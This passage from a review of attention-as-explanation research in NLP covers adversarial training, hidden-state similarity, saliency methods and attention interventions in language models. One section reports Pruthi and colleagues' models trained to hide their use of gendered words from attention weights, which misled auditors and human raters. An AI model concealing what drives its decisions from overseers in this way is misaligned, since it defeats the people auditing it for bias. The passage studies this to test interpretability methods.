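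Later work found limits to adversarial training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that it did not produce different attention on question answering and sentence-pair tasks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) made adversaries harder to find by adding a training objective that ties hidden states more closely to their words. With one version of this objective, shuffling the attention weights lowered performance on SST by 18 to 20 points, compared with 5 to 6.5 points for the ordinary models. When the weights were not shuffled, adding the objective lowered performance by less than one point.

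### Models that hide which words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to rely on a chosen set of words without showing it in their attention weights. They added a penalty to the loss that grows with the total attention weight on those words. One of their models was the basic readout, with a learned query and uncontextualized embeddings.

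They tested it on three tasks in which the chosen words are important. The model had to identify a person's gender from a biography labelled by its pronouns, tell physicians from surgeons in data where gender is a useful clue, and classify the sentiment of film-review sentences from SST, each followed by an unrelated Wikipedia sentence. In the last task, the chosen words were the whole film-review sentence. The table shows accuracy, with the attention on the chosen words in brackets.

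| Task | Chosen words removed or anonymized | Ordinary training | Strong penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 66.8% | 100% (99.2%) | 99.2% (0.8%) |
| Occupation | 93.8% | 96.3% (51.4%) | 96.2% (1.3%) |
| Sentiment | 48.9% | 70.7% (48.4%) | 48.4% (8.7%) |

In the first two tasks, almost none of the model's reliance on the chosen words showed in its attention weights. Larger sentiment values made up for the lower attention to these words, the same exchange that leaves a word count's labels unchanged. A pronoun with 0.8% of the weight contributes as much to the average as it would with 99.2% only if its dot product with the output vector is 124 times as large. Pruthi and colleagues found that the pronouns' embeddings grew considerably during training.

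When the pronouns' attention weights were set to zero after training, the accuracy of the basic readout fell to about 50%, so its predictions had depended on those small weights. An LSTM trained with the same penalty still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because the neighbouring hidden states also contained the pronouns' information.

The sentiment task was the exception. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the simpler models had too few parameters for it. This is probably not the whole explanation for the basic readout, because rescaling the sentiment values to offset a change in the logits preserves every label. But training has to find these values for thousands of review words instead of a handful of pronouns. BERT kept its accuracy above 90% on this task, even when every head gave the review less than 0.001% of its attention.

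The deception also worked on people, although the study had only three participants. They looked at highlighted words from LSTMs that distinguished physicians from surgeons with about 96% accuracy. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when shown ordinary attention, but none when shown the penalized attention. They rated the penalized highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Highlights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training got only 1.00, because they mostly marked a single uninformative word.

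These results show that an auditor cannot conclude that a model ignores gender just because gendered words get little attention. The models were trained to hide what they used, however, so the results do not show that attention misleads readers in the same way after ordinary training.

### When hidden states are nearly alike

If all the hidden states in a text were identical, every set of attention weights would produce the same average. Mohankumar and colleagues argue that an LSTM's hidden states are similar enough that shuffling the weights has little effect. They measured the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean state of its text, which is 1 if all states point in the same direction. They then trained LSTMs with an added penalty on this similarity.

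| Measure | SST | IMDB | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity, ordinary LSTM | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Similarity, random vectors | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Similarity, LSTM with penalty | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy, ordinary → penalty | 81.8% → 80.0% | 89.5% → 88.5% | 95.6% → 95.4% |
| Correlation of attention with gradients | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Attention on a sufficient set of words | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.47 → 0.76 | 0.44 → 0.57 |

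The last row refers to a small set of words, chosen by a separately trained system, from which the model could still predict accurately. In the ordinary LSTM, these words got less than half of the attention on each of the three datasets.

Punctuation received much of the remaining attention. On Yelp, it made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. The penalty reduced that share of attention to 3.1%. Annotators preferred the new model's highlights for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews. The new model also changed its prediction after fewer removals in Serrano and Smith's test, so the improvement went beyond plausibility.

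The similarity between states only roughly indicates how much the attention weights matter, because the output depends on the states' dot products with the output vector. Two states can point in similar directions and still have different dot products with that vector.

### One text or two

Vashishth and colleagues argue that the dispute had focused on the wrong tasks. In tasks with only one text, the query is the same for every input. They describe attention in these tasks as a gate that lets more of some hidden states through than others, and conclude that its weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. In tasks with two texts, the query depends on the second text, and changing the weights lowers accuracy far more than in single-text tasks.

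Their SNLI results have a simpler explanation, however. The classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the prediction only through the attention weights. With uniform weights, the model has no access to the second sentence, and its accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among three labels would give. The drop of 41.8 points shows that attention is necessary in this design, but not that the weights rank the words of the first sentence by importance.

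Attention still matters to the decision when it is described as a gate, because a word's logit and sentiment value together determine its effect on the label in the basic readout.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. For IMDB reviews, the participants said yes in 84% of cases with the original weights and in 12% with shuffled weights. The model's accuracy in these samples was 91% with the original weights and 84% with shuffled weights. The prediction therefore doesn't necessarily depend on attention that looks sensible to readers.

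### Using other importance measures instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to find the most important input words when saliency methods, such as gradients and word deletion, exist for this purpose. Saliency methods take into account the whole calculation from input words to output, while an attention weight describes only one step. Bastings and Filippova note that computing a gradient takes only one additional pass through the network, so convenience is not a strong argument for attention.

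Their argument applies to a developer who wants a faithful ranking of the input words. They consider studying attention's role inside a model legitimate, and they accept that attention may help users with other goals. They also warn that saliency methods can be unreliable and that a list of word scores cannot fully explain a complex model.

A recent comparison supports their preference for other measures but also shows how much those measures vary. In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) built a transformer that replaces the softmax with squared dot products and tested it on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that justify each label. One measure they compared was integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the actual text.

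In 44% of sentence pairs, deleting the word ranked first by an exact version of integrated gradients changed the new model's answer. Gradient times input reached 43%, and leave-one-out did better than both. No ranking could have exceeded 53%, because no single deletion changed the answer in the remaining pairs. For a softmax transformer of the same size, integrated gradients reached only 31% to 32%.

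The new model's attention weights explained its answers less well than its integrated gradients did, but both matched the human highlights about equally well. Rankings based only on a word's position in the sentence matched the highlights even better. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice not to measure faithfulness by human judgment.

### Interventions in language models

Researchers have also changed attention inside language models. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) examined articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. These tokens can matter for predicting later text. At 16 of 21 distances from a target word in OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions with line breaks changed the target's probability more than replacing the same number of content words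 did. This never happened in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

To test whether these words are useful because of the attention they receive, Dangal and Shakya raised the words' attention logits by up to 2 in every layer. The largest change increased average attention on the words by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens. It made no clear difference to the behaviour of GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and its effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed preliminary signs of harm. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words contribute through the information in their hidden states rather than the amount of attention they receive.

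The experiment may have been too weak to settle this. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its weight relative to an unchanged token by 7.4, so an increase of 16% to 24% is surprisingly small. Dangal and Shakya did not check the increase at the longer distances where they found no effect, and they ran each LLaMA model with only two random seeds.

Other interventions remove whole attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews this work and describes a shift from looking at attention patterns to testing what happens when heads are removed. In one study it cites, Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. The heads with the largest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important. Kadem and Zheng consider attention patterns useful for suggesting hypotheses,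 which interventions must then test.

Removing a head shows what that component does, but it doesn't show which part of a review determined the label, as removing a word can. It can also underestimate the head's importance, because removing one of two heads that do the same job has little effect.

Some researchers still present attention weights as explanations in new systems. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a court case and presents the sentences with the most attention as its reasons. Each law has its own learned queries, used for every case. The model encodes each sentence separately, so a sentence's vector contains no information from the rest of the case. This avoids one of the main problems with LSTMs, but the weights still do not show whether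 a sentence supports or opposes the prediction.

### Which results apply to uncontextualized words

Serrano and Smith also trained networks without any layer that mixes words. In these networks, it took far fewer removals to change the predicted class, and ranking by attention generally did as well as ranking by gradient or better. Ranking by the product of the two was still often more efficient. The networks without context were less accurate, scoring 58.2% on Yelp compared with 62.3% for those with a recurrent layer below the same kind of readout. Jain and Wallace similarly found that the correlation between attention and leave-one-out was on average about 0.375 higher in their model without context than in the LSTM.

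In such a readout, removing a vector from the average is the same as removing the word from the text. The vector for "was" cannot contain information about "waste", so the model cannot use one word by attending to another. The similarity of LSTM states is also less of a concern, because training moves the embeddings of positive and negative words in opposite directions along the output vector.

The findings about missing signs and interchangeable words carry over to this model because they follow from the averaging. A small weight paired with a large embedding can also hide a word's influence, as Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated in this same model. Ordinary training can produce a milder version of this effect, because the relative learning rates of the query and the output side affect how much weight the predictive words get.

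Wiegreffe and Pinter's context-free model also shows that a readout of this kind may hardly need learned attention weights. Compared with uniform weights, learned weights raised the model's F1 score by only 0.005 on SST and 0.025 on IMDB. Probes on language-model activations also use a learned query, but their input vectors already contain context, so they are more closely comparable to the LSTM results.
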